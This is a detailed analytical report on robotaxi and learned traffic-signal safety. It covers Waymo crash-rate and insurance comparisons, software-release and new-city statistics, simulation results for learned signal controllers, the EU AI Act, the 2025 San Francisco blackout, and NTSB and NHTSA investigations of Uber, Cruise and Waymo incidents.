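Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, because until 2025 the federal reporting rule covered even trivial contact. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of 736 crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. Waymo's resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

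The comparison depends heavily on a subjective judgement about which crashes people would report. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes in the sample would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But for Waymo to be only level with human drivers, a reasonable person would have to report about 203 of the 372, over three times as many as the researchers found, and they had already counted every "maybe" as reportable. It is hard to believe that they misjudged so many cases, or that Waymo overstated its mileage threefold, which would also erase the difference.

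The study is not fully independent of Waymo's own, since it uses the company's mileage and two of its three authors helped to write the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers. But it uses neither the spatial adjustment nor the estimate of unreported crashes, the two steps in Waymo's method that a sceptic would most want to remove.

Insurance claims provide another check. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles and found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Those claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than the general vehicle population's. Two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate, and an exact confidence interval for the 92% reduction runs from about 71% to 99%.

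In the claims study, Swiss Re also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars have better brakes and more driver assistance, which might by themselves explain its results. Against these newer cars, Waymo's reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%.

Professional drivers would be a useful comparison for robotaxis because they make similar trips. Waymo says no public data allow this comparison across a wide range of outcomes. Chen and Shladover (2024) attempted one within San Francisco, between Uber drivers, supervised test vehicles, and the driverless cars of Waymo and of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company.

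Comparing driverless cars with the average driver also does not test whether they meet the legal standard of a competent and careful driver. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and researchers cannot remove them from the benchmark because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo compares its system with an attentive driver only in simulation. Crash rates do not count dangerous driving that ends without a collision, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus.

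### Rear-end crashes and empty cars

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash. These are its injury crashes through June 2026, next to the number that the benchmark predicts.

| Type of crash | Predicted | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
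| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In a rear-end crash between two vehicles, one driver strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers are in each position equally often. A fleet that never ran into anyone, but that other drivers ran into at the ordinary rate, would therefore have half as many rear-end crashes as human drivers, which is close to Waymo's reduction of 48%.

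Teoh and colleagues were able to separate rear-end crashes in which Waymo's car hit the vehicle ahead from those in which it was hit from behind. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but this estimate rests on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval includes no reduction. Together with the newer figures, this suggests that Waymo's cars have almost stopped hitting vehicles ahead, but that the rate at which they are hit from behind has not fallen much.

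It is harder to determine whether robotaxis provoke some of these crashes, for example by braking when no human would. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from all US operators and found that automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Jang warns that unexpected braking would distort this ratio by increasing the number of times the car is struck. The study found no sign of this problem, since automated cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers. But a car that brakes suddenly may well still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so these figures do not rule the problem out.

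Robotaxis, unlike human-driven cars, also often drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Jang found injuries in 66% of human-driven crashes, 28% of all driverless crashes, and 44% of driverless crashes in which the car was occupied. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity.

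A car without a driver has one fewer person to injure, which weakens the injury figures as evidence of good driving, although the empty seat does prevent injuries. It cannot explain the whole reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes also fell by 82%.

The results also apply only to the kinds of roads in the data. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Off freeways, nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. Nobody had the mileage data to compare crash rates at the same speed limit, so robotaxis' lower rate of serious injury may partly reflect slower roads.

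### Fleets that publish no mileage

The evidence so far concerns one company, Waymo. Other US operators must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. As IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, this makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, the year the company stopped driverless operations. The missing distance matters because the cars' crash rate would have been about the same as that of human drivers if they had driven 10 million miles, but twice as high if they had driven 5 million. The study found only ten such crashes for Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, including those with a safety driver, and this number is equally hard to interpret without the distance.

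Tesla has many crashes in the federal data, but most of its reports concern driver assistance, which a human should be supervising, so they provide little information about Tesla's driverless service. A large fleet will also produce many reports even if each car is safe. The data has a still larger gap for Chinese robotaxi fleets, because the US reporting order does not apply to crashes in China.

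Because mileage data are missing, Jang's study compared the types of crash in each group. It used a language model to classify the written reports of 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, and compared them with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large in the driverless group as in the human-driven group. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller.

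A smaller share of crashes does not prove a lower crash rate. If a company's cars had far more rear-end crashes than human drivers, every other type would make up a smaller share of their crashes, even at the same rate. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the study, so the findings are only weak evidence about other companies. The results agree with Waymo's crash rates, which fell most at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

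The federal reports are also hard to interpret. Waymo writes "none" in the field for driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" returns 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company. Towing is a poor sign of a severe crash, because companies often tow a robotaxi when it cannot resume driving by itself. Companies can also redact the written account of a crash. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly every report, and some accounts were blacked out completely.

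They recommend that NHTSA require monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. This seems a modest request, because every operator must already know how far its cars have driven. Without the mileage, regulators and passengers can't tell whether a fleet has few crashes because it is safe or because it drives little.

### When the software changes

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, some of which no longer run on any car. At the pace of early 2026, the whole fleet would take about seven weeks to drive 24 million miles on a new release. If it had no serious-injury crashes over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/24, or 0.125, such crashes per million miles for that release.

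This rate of 0.125 is below the human benchmark of 0.21, so the company could show fairly quickly that the release was better than the average driver. But it is about 11 times the rate of Waymo's fleet to date. A release with three times the old rate would still have a 45% chance of completing the 24 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Showing that the new release was no worse than its predecessors would take about 271 million miles without such a crash, and the company would have replaced the release by then.

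Types of crash that happen more often can give an earlier warning. At Waymo's usual rate, 24 million miles should produce about 16 injury crashes of any severity. If the company investigated whenever there were 24 or more, it would have a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect a doubling of the rate more than 90% of the time. But about half of these crashes are rear-end collisions. A software release that was worse only at noticing pedestrians could double pedestrian injuries while adding less than one crash to the total.

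Waymo defends combining data from its releases by arguing that recent miles make up most of the total and that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers. Combining releases is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far. An authority deciding about a particular release has a different question to answer, and Waymo itself relies on its safety case for that decision.

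Miles driven on earlier software should count towards a new release to the extent that the two versions behave alike. A correction to how the car chooses a pick-up point might leave nearly all of the record relevant. If the company retrains a large perception model, the record's relevance depends on whether results from simulation and the road show that both versions drive alike.

Insurers estimate a group's rate as Z times its own observed rate plus (1 − Z) times the average of all groups. The weight Z, called credibility, rises towards 1 as the group gains experience, and it is also higher when groups differ a lot from one another. Jang applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes of all severities over about 116 million miles in four cities. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, but its record was so short that its weight was only 0.115. The average for all the cities was 5.59, so the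 estimate for Austin was 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1.

Jang also used a more elaborate model to separate the effects of cities and software versions. The estimated differences between versions were larger than those between cities, which would be a strong argument against pooling if the estimates were reliable. However, Waymo publishes miles by city and not by version, so a version may appear to have many crashes only because it drove most of the miles.

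### Entering a new city

A new city raises the same problem, because the software's record doesn't cover the streets there. Jang's model predicts a city's crash rates from how closely it resembles the cities where Waymo already drives, using features such as intersection density and how much people walk. By these measures, Boston is much like San Francisco, and Denver is much like Austin and Phoenix.

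The predictions were very uncertain. For Miami, the 95% interval ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of 250. The central predictions for all three new cities were between 0.7 and 1.2, but the four existing cities all had rates of at least 2.9, which is a good reason to distrust the model's absolute figures. Jang also estimated that it would take data from about 12 cities to show reliably that this way of measuring similarity improves predictions.

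Local experience is therefore hard to replace. The next table applies the rule of three to cities where Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, and gives the equivalent limits for cities with one or two such crashes.

| City | Million miles | Serious-injury crashes | 95% upper limit, per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
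| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The first three cities' records are each enough to show that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver, and Austin's is barely enough. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta or Los Angeles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the distance it has driven in Atlanta, and they would have none about 15% of the time. Waymo would need to drive roughly 5 million more miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash before that city's record alone could show that its cars are safer.

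## Simulations and field trials of learned traffic signals

Learned traffic signals have no crash record comparable to Waymo's. Researchers have tested learned controllers mostly in simulation, and cities that try new signal software usually measure delay and stops. The safety of learned signals therefore depends largely on older equipment that limits what the learned controller can do.

### One decision at a four-way junction

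A learned controller repeats a cycle of state, action and reward. The state is what the detectors report, such as the queue on each approach. The action is the choice of the next phase, such as green for the side street. The reward is a score for the result, often the negative of the total delay. Over many simulated decisions, a neural network learns to estimate the total future reward of each action. On the street, the controller picks the action with the highest estimate.

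Suppose two cars are queueing on the main road, which has a green light, and nine on the side street. Every ten seconds, the controller decides which road gets the green light. A green light lets one car through per second, and switching takes five seconds, during which no cars move. Assume that no more cars arrive.

If the main road keeps its green, its two cars leave after one and two seconds while the nine side-street cars wait the full ten, for a total delay of 3 + 90 = 93 car-seconds. If the controller switches, the two main-road cars wait ten seconds each (20 car-seconds). The nine side-street cars wait five seconds for the change (45), then five of them leave one by one (15) while the last four wait another five seconds (20), bringing the total to 100 car-seconds.

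| Choice | Delay in the next 10 seconds | Delay after that, until both queues clear | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the main road green | 93 | 90 | −183 |
| Switch to the side street | 100 | 43 | −143 |

A well-trained network would switch the signal. Keeping the green looks slightly better for the next ten seconds, but it leaves all nine cars on the side street.

How a learned signal controller behaves depends on its reward. Suppose engineers reward throughput, the number of cars that cross, and the main road has a long queue while one car waits on the side street. Keeping the main road green for another 20 seconds lets 20 cars through. Using that time to serve the side street and switch back lets through one car from the side street and five from the main road. A controller that maximises throughput will leave the side-street driver waiting until the main queue clears, which may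 not happen until after the rush hour.

Total delay is a better reward, but it counts a driver's fifth minute of waiting the same as the first. If the detectors register only vehicles, twenty people waiting at the kerb add nothing to the measured delay. A push button helps, but it doesn't count the people waiting.

*Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) tries to balance the two aims in its title, and tests its controller in simulation on a full day of traffic from a junction in Freiburg, Germany. Traffic fell almost to zero at night, so every controller in the test eventually released all the vehicles. A daily count of vehicles served would therefore not reveal very long waits on a side street. A city should ask for the longest individual waits, which would reveal them, and for the reward formula, which AMLAS-RL already requires developers to record.

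### The layer beneath the model

In most designs, the learned controller can only request a phase. Ordinary signal logic decides when the change may happen and enforces times that engineers set in advance. A minimum green prevents the lights from changing again before drivers have reacted. Yellow gives an approaching driver time to stop, and a common formula for its length is t + v/(2a), where t is the driver's reaction time, v the speed and a the braking rate. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with a one-second reaction and braking at 3 m/s², this gives about 3.2 seconds.

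An all-red period then lets the last car clear the junction. A 6-metre car crossing a 15-metre junction at the same speed needs about 1.6 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.1 metres per second needs about 13 seconds to cross a 14-metre road, and the controller may not shorten this time however long the queue of cars becomes.

A conflict monitor sits beneath this logic as a separate device, which retraining the learned controller cannot affect. It reads the voltages on the wires to the lamps and compares them with a list of permitted combinations. If two conflicting greens appear together for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and sets the junction to flashing red, which American drivers must treat as a stop sign. The monitor is much simpler than those built around a car's driving model, because it doesn't have to perceive anything on the street.

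Barring a hardware fault, these protections prevent conflicting greens and dangerously short yellows, but drivers can still run red lights. A controller that ends the main road's green 80 times an hour instead of 40 makes twice as many drivers decide late whether to brake hard or drive through. Engineers can set a maximum green time so that the side street eventually gets its turn, but if they set it high to keep traffic moving, pedestrians will wait longer and some will cross on red.

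The layer also depends on the detectors. If a sensor misses a lone cyclist on the side street, the controller may never give that street a green, without breaking any rule. Someone who fed in false queue lengths could hold a road at red for as long as the maximum green allowed, and the conflict monitor would not react because the lamps would still show a permitted combination. The layer also protects only one junction. Ten neighbouring junctions can each follow every rule and together send more cars into a short street than it can hold, until the queue blocks the junction behind it.

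### Gains in simulation

Learned controllers usually do well in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports an average delay of 27.2 seconds per vehicle in medium traffic with a learned controller. That is 34% less than the 41.5 seconds with vehicle-actuated control, which lengthens or ends greens as cars arrive, and 46% less than the 50.7 seconds with a fixed timetable.

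*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that researchers often test learned controllers mainly against fixed timetables, which are easier to beat than the adaptive control it describes as the prevailing practice. An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), used commercial controllers as the baseline, including the British system MOVA. The learned controllers did better overall, although MOVA and the learned controller performed almost equally well in the first experiment. A city that already has good adaptive signals should therefore expect a smaller gain than comparisons with fixed timetables suggest.

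The 2021 study also found that controllers trained on light, uniform traffic still beat the commercial systems when demand was five times higher than any in training. But *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists unexpected demand among the main obstacles to deployment. They may both be right, because the first study concerned individual junctions and the second concerns corridors, where traffic released by one signal queues at the next.

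### From the simulator to the street

*The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) reviews the obstacles to using learned signal controllers on real streets, including faulty detectors, simulations that don't match the site, regulation, and the drawbacks of letting a controller learn by trial and error among real drivers. Müller and Sabatelli (2023) wrote in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control* that nobody had yet put a reinforcement-learning controller into practice. They trained controllers in one simulator and tested them on the same junction in another. Varying the simulation's parameters during training improved the results, as did training the model to adapt quickly.

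Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used the same idea on a larger scale in *Sim2Signal*. They built ten simulated road networks based on places in the United States, Germany and China, and adjusted two environments until a controller performed about equally well in both. Then they changed one thing at a time in the environment that stood in for the real world, and tested 18 methods of recovering the lost performance.

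| What changed | Examples | Effect on the controller | Could the methods recover the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before a requested phase starts | 20 to 60 seconds, as with a countdown display | Largest increase in travel time | Mostly, by predicting the traffic at the moment of change |
| Phase rules | Minimum green, fixed sequences | Among the smallest increases | Mostly |
| Sensing | Noise, dead detectors, a view of only 10 to 100 metres | In between | Not reliably |
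| Traffic behaviour | Rain, snow, heavily loaded vehicles | In between | Not reliably |
| The city's objective | More weight on safety, emissions or fairness | Always worse than a controller trained on the true objective | One method of three helped |

The result for phase rules suggests that a learned controller can obey the usual timing rules without losing much of its advantage. Limiting the controller's choices to the phases that were legal at that moment helped further, because it then never requested an illegal phase.

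The sensing results are more worrying. Reducing the detection zone caused the largest typical loss of any sensing fault. A 10-metre zone holds only one or two cars per lane, so the controller cannot distinguish a short queue from a long one. Dead detectors caused the smallest typical loss, but even the best method often made performance worse in that case. An engineer who installs a "robust" controller to guard against sensor failure could therefore end up with longer delays than with an ordinary one.

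Only one of the three methods improved results when the city's objective differed from the one used in training. It estimated the city's actual objective from trial runs and retrained the controller to meet it. It could not do worse than the original controller, because it kept that controller as an option. The other two methods typically produced worse results than no correction.

The "real" world in Al Rafi and colleagues' study was still a simulation, and it contained no pedestrians. Real streets combine several of these differences at once. A method that worked on one network could fail on another, so a city cannot rely on results from elsewhere. It could first test the controller at its own junctions by recording what it would have done while the old system continues to operate the signals. This would safely expose odd requests and faulty detectors, but it could not show how traffic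 would respond to the controller's choices.

### What cities have measured

Some of the best-known "AI" signals on real streets don't use a learned policy. Surtrac, for example, plans its green lights with a scheduling algorithm. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first installed it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012. They compared test drives before and after, and reported about 25% less travel time and 40% less waiting. The trial is good evidence that responsive signals can reduce delay, but it doesn't show how a neural network would behave at the same junctions.

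In China, Alibaba's City Brain has operated on a much larger scale. Alibaba, which sells the system, reported that traffic in a pilot district of Hangzhou moved about 15% faster. City Brain also detects crashes and clears routes for ambulances, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the signals.

Google's Green Light models traffic using driving data from Google Maps and recommends changes to existing signal plans, which city engineers can accept or reject. According to Google (2025), the system covered 114 junctions in Boston and operated in 18 cities by May 2025, and could cut stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* confirms that the city has retimed or coordinated more than 100 junctions, but this count does not show how much traffic or emissions improved.

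The 30% figure is a maximum, not an average. Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* explains that the company estimated stops by comparing traffic before and after changes in 2022 and 2023, and that the emissions figures are modelled. A before-and-after comparison can include effects that the software did not cause, such as those of a school holiday. Switching between the old and new plans in alternate weeks would largely solve this problem, and it would take little work because engineers can apply a recommendation in about five minutes.

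The traffic engineer Henry Liu tested a similar tool in Birmingham, Michigan, where time spent at junctions fell by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%. Liu gives these numbers little weight because Birmingham's fixed timetable used old traffic counts. "It's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to," Liu says in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* Updating the timetable with new counts might have achieved some of the same improvement.

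These results all concern delay, speed, stops or emissions, not crashes. Fewer stops might reduce rear-end collisions, but faster traffic could make the remaining crashes more severe. A single junction has too few crashes to show the net effect on safety. If 114 junctions had two injury crashes each per year, the total would be 228. A comparison of one year before with one year after could not distinguish a 10% rise from chance and would only just detect a 20% rise.

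Vancouver's Green Light pilot began on 17 July 2026 and will run until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. Besides delay, the city could record red-light running, near misses and pedestrian waits, which are common enough to compare within months and much more directly related to safety than the number of stops.

### Signals under the EU AI Act

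The EU's AI Act may soon require more evidence for some of these systems. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. The provider will then have to manage the system's risks and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness, security and transparency. These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027.

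The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic without directly triggering any change. On this reading, Green Light would probably not be high-risk, because engineers decide whether to use its advice. The draft also limits the category to operators that a member state has identified as critical entities, so the same controller could be high-risk in one city and unregulated by these rules in another.

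The guidelines date from May, before the July regulation changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software meant solely to optimise performance does not meet the first condition. A company that sells a controller purely to cut delay could argue that it does not meet the second either, because the conflict monitor would prevent the controller from putting road users on a collision course. The draft guidelines do tell assessors to consider backup systems.

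The guidelines weaken this argument. For one type of traffic control system, they list gridlock and blocked ambulances among the possible results of a malfunction, and a conflict monitor prevents neither. The Commission should settle the point before December 2027. Controllers already on the market by then need not comply until their design changes significantly, which raises the question of whether retraining counts as a significant change. But the Act requires systems intended for public authorities, including most city signals, to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

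### When the signals went dark

Signals and driverless cars can also fail together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. A conflict monitor could not help, since the flashing red lights it triggers also need electricity. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

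*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with a state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stoppages, not cars.

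One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked firefighters at the burning substation, and a third blocked a unit on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

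The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. That seems right but incomplete. Asking for help at a confusing junction is sensible for one car, but hundreds of cars shared the same small group of helpers. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all 70 had been free and each request had taken one minute, simultaneous requests from 829 cars would have taken about 12 minutes to clear.

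The cars' design also mattered, because they waited in places where this did harm. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the jams show why SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. A car that stops in a junction to wait for a response has not reached a safe state in any useful sense.

Learned signals could worsen jams caused by stalled robotaxis. If a robotaxi stalls at a working signal, the detectors register a growing queue behind it. A controller trained on ordinary traffic would treat the queue as demand and might keep giving green to the blocked lane while the cross street fills up. Neither the car's developer nor the signal's developer would find this problem by testing only its own system. The European Commission's proposal on fleet-wide failures, for the next phase of the UN rules, covers only the vehicles.

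Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described several changes. It can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product manager Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also trained more hotline staff and began to rank problems by urgency. Skipping the request for remote assistance removes the bottleneck but also removes a human check at junctions where drivers and pedestrians are improvising. Waymo should therefore have to show how its cars perform at dark signals without remote assistance.

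Waymo would not tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote assistant supports, or when it would have more capacity. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. In June 2025, well before the power cut, dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

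On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the holiday celebrations. San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California for statewide standards on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

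## What incident investigations have been able to establish

Federal investigators can demand the kind of answers that Waymo withheld from San Francisco officials after the blackout. They trace a single event back to its causes, which nobody can do from a crash rate. They have documented several faults that the developers' own tests missed.

### Who investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and NHTSA both investigate driverless cars in the United States. The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another, but it cannot fine a company or order a recall. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can force a manufacturer to fix them. It normally begins with a preliminary evaluation, and after a recall it may open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

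NTSB investigations are thorough and slow. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report on a series of illegal school bus passes in Texas and Georgia to take 12 to 24 months. Companies take part as "parties" to an investigation. Waymo and the Austin school district are parties to this case, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The company's participation gives investigators access to engineers who understand the software, but also makes investigators depend on the company whose car they are investigating.

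NHTSA can compel a company to answer in detail. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video of each incident, starting at least 30 seconds before any possible violation, and for the software version the car was running. It also requested recordings of any remote assistance, and renderings of the path the car had planned and the paths it had predicted for others. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA also required a brief explanation of each decision that led to a collision or a possible violation. Waymo writes these explanations itself, so NHTSA can rely on them only as far as it can check them against the recordings.

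Police investigate whether anyone broke the law. The company involved usually starts investigating first, because it already has the data. Britain has independent investigators for accidents in the air, at sea and on the railways, but not on the roads. Its Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to find their causes, not to assign blame.

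### What the car records

The company's log is by far the most detailed source. It can include the sensor readings, the objects the software detected, the paths it predicted and the plan it chose. Engineers can also replay the log on two software releases, which an outsider with only the video cannot do. If the simulated car stays behind a school bus on the old release and moves off on the new one, a change between the two releases is the likely cause.

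Many cars also have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash. It typically saves this data when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes abruptly. Neither happens when a car illegally passes a school bus, and hitting a pedestrian may not slow a heavy car enough to trigger the recorder.

The data storage system that the UN rules require (DSSAD) is separate from this recorder. A May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the record to include camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. An investigator could use these images to see whether a child was visible, without first asking the company for its log. The images would not show how the software had classified the child or where it predicted she would go.

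The public sees much less than the regulator. In the public copy of Waymo's answers to NHTSA about a collision with a child, the spaces below NHTSA's questions are blank, apparently because the answers are confidential. Among other things, NHTSA asked how often each car has driven through a school zone and how Waymo determines the speed limit there.

### Tempe and San Francisco

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The police chief initially said the crash would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or the software was driving, but her department later concluded that it was "entirely avoidable".

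According to the car's records, it detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. It was then 378 feet away and travelling at 43 mph, and could have stopped in about 90 feet. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path for each class. It did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic stops, and had not designed the system to alert the safety driver. The driver was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

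The NTSB found that the failure came after Uber's software had detected the pedestrian, so a test that counted only detections would have recorded this encounter as a success. The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed, and its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* also lists Uber's oversight of its safety drivers, its safety culture, and state and federal policy among the issues investigators examined. Images from the car's cameras alone would have revealed none of this, since the changing classifications were in Uber's logs and the rest was in its procedures.

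In a later case, the software misclassified the collision itself. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. The robotaxi stopped with her underneath. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over, so the car moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible way to reach a mitigated risk condition after a side impact, but here it made her injuries worse.

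Cruise and California's Department of Motor Vehicles then disputed what video Cruise had shown the department. The department said that Cruise first showed it footage ending with the initial stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full recording over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise has since admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. The full recording existed from the first day, but regulators could get it only from Cruise.

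### How a software update sent cars past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

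On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Topka asked whether Waymo had a fix, would file a recall, and would stop driving at the start and end of the school day, as the district had requested.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which manufacturers fill in themselves. The software had long included features to keep a car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the stop arm was still out.

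| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that changed the prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on a hotfix, outside its normal release schedule |
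| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The courtesy feature had caused no such trouble before the update, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average, but the two together caused the violations. Tests of the prediction model alone could easily have missed the problem, because a small change in a predicted path matters only when another part of the software uses it to decide whether to move. Running a set of school bus scenarios on every release would have been much more likely to catch it.

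Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, and the company fixed the fault about two months after the wide deployment. The cars drove about 18 million miles in that time, based on NHTSA's estimate of the fleet's mileage rate. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. Every car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall, so the filing did not change how the cars drove. It did put the explanation on the public record and allow NHTSA to check later whether the remedy had worked.

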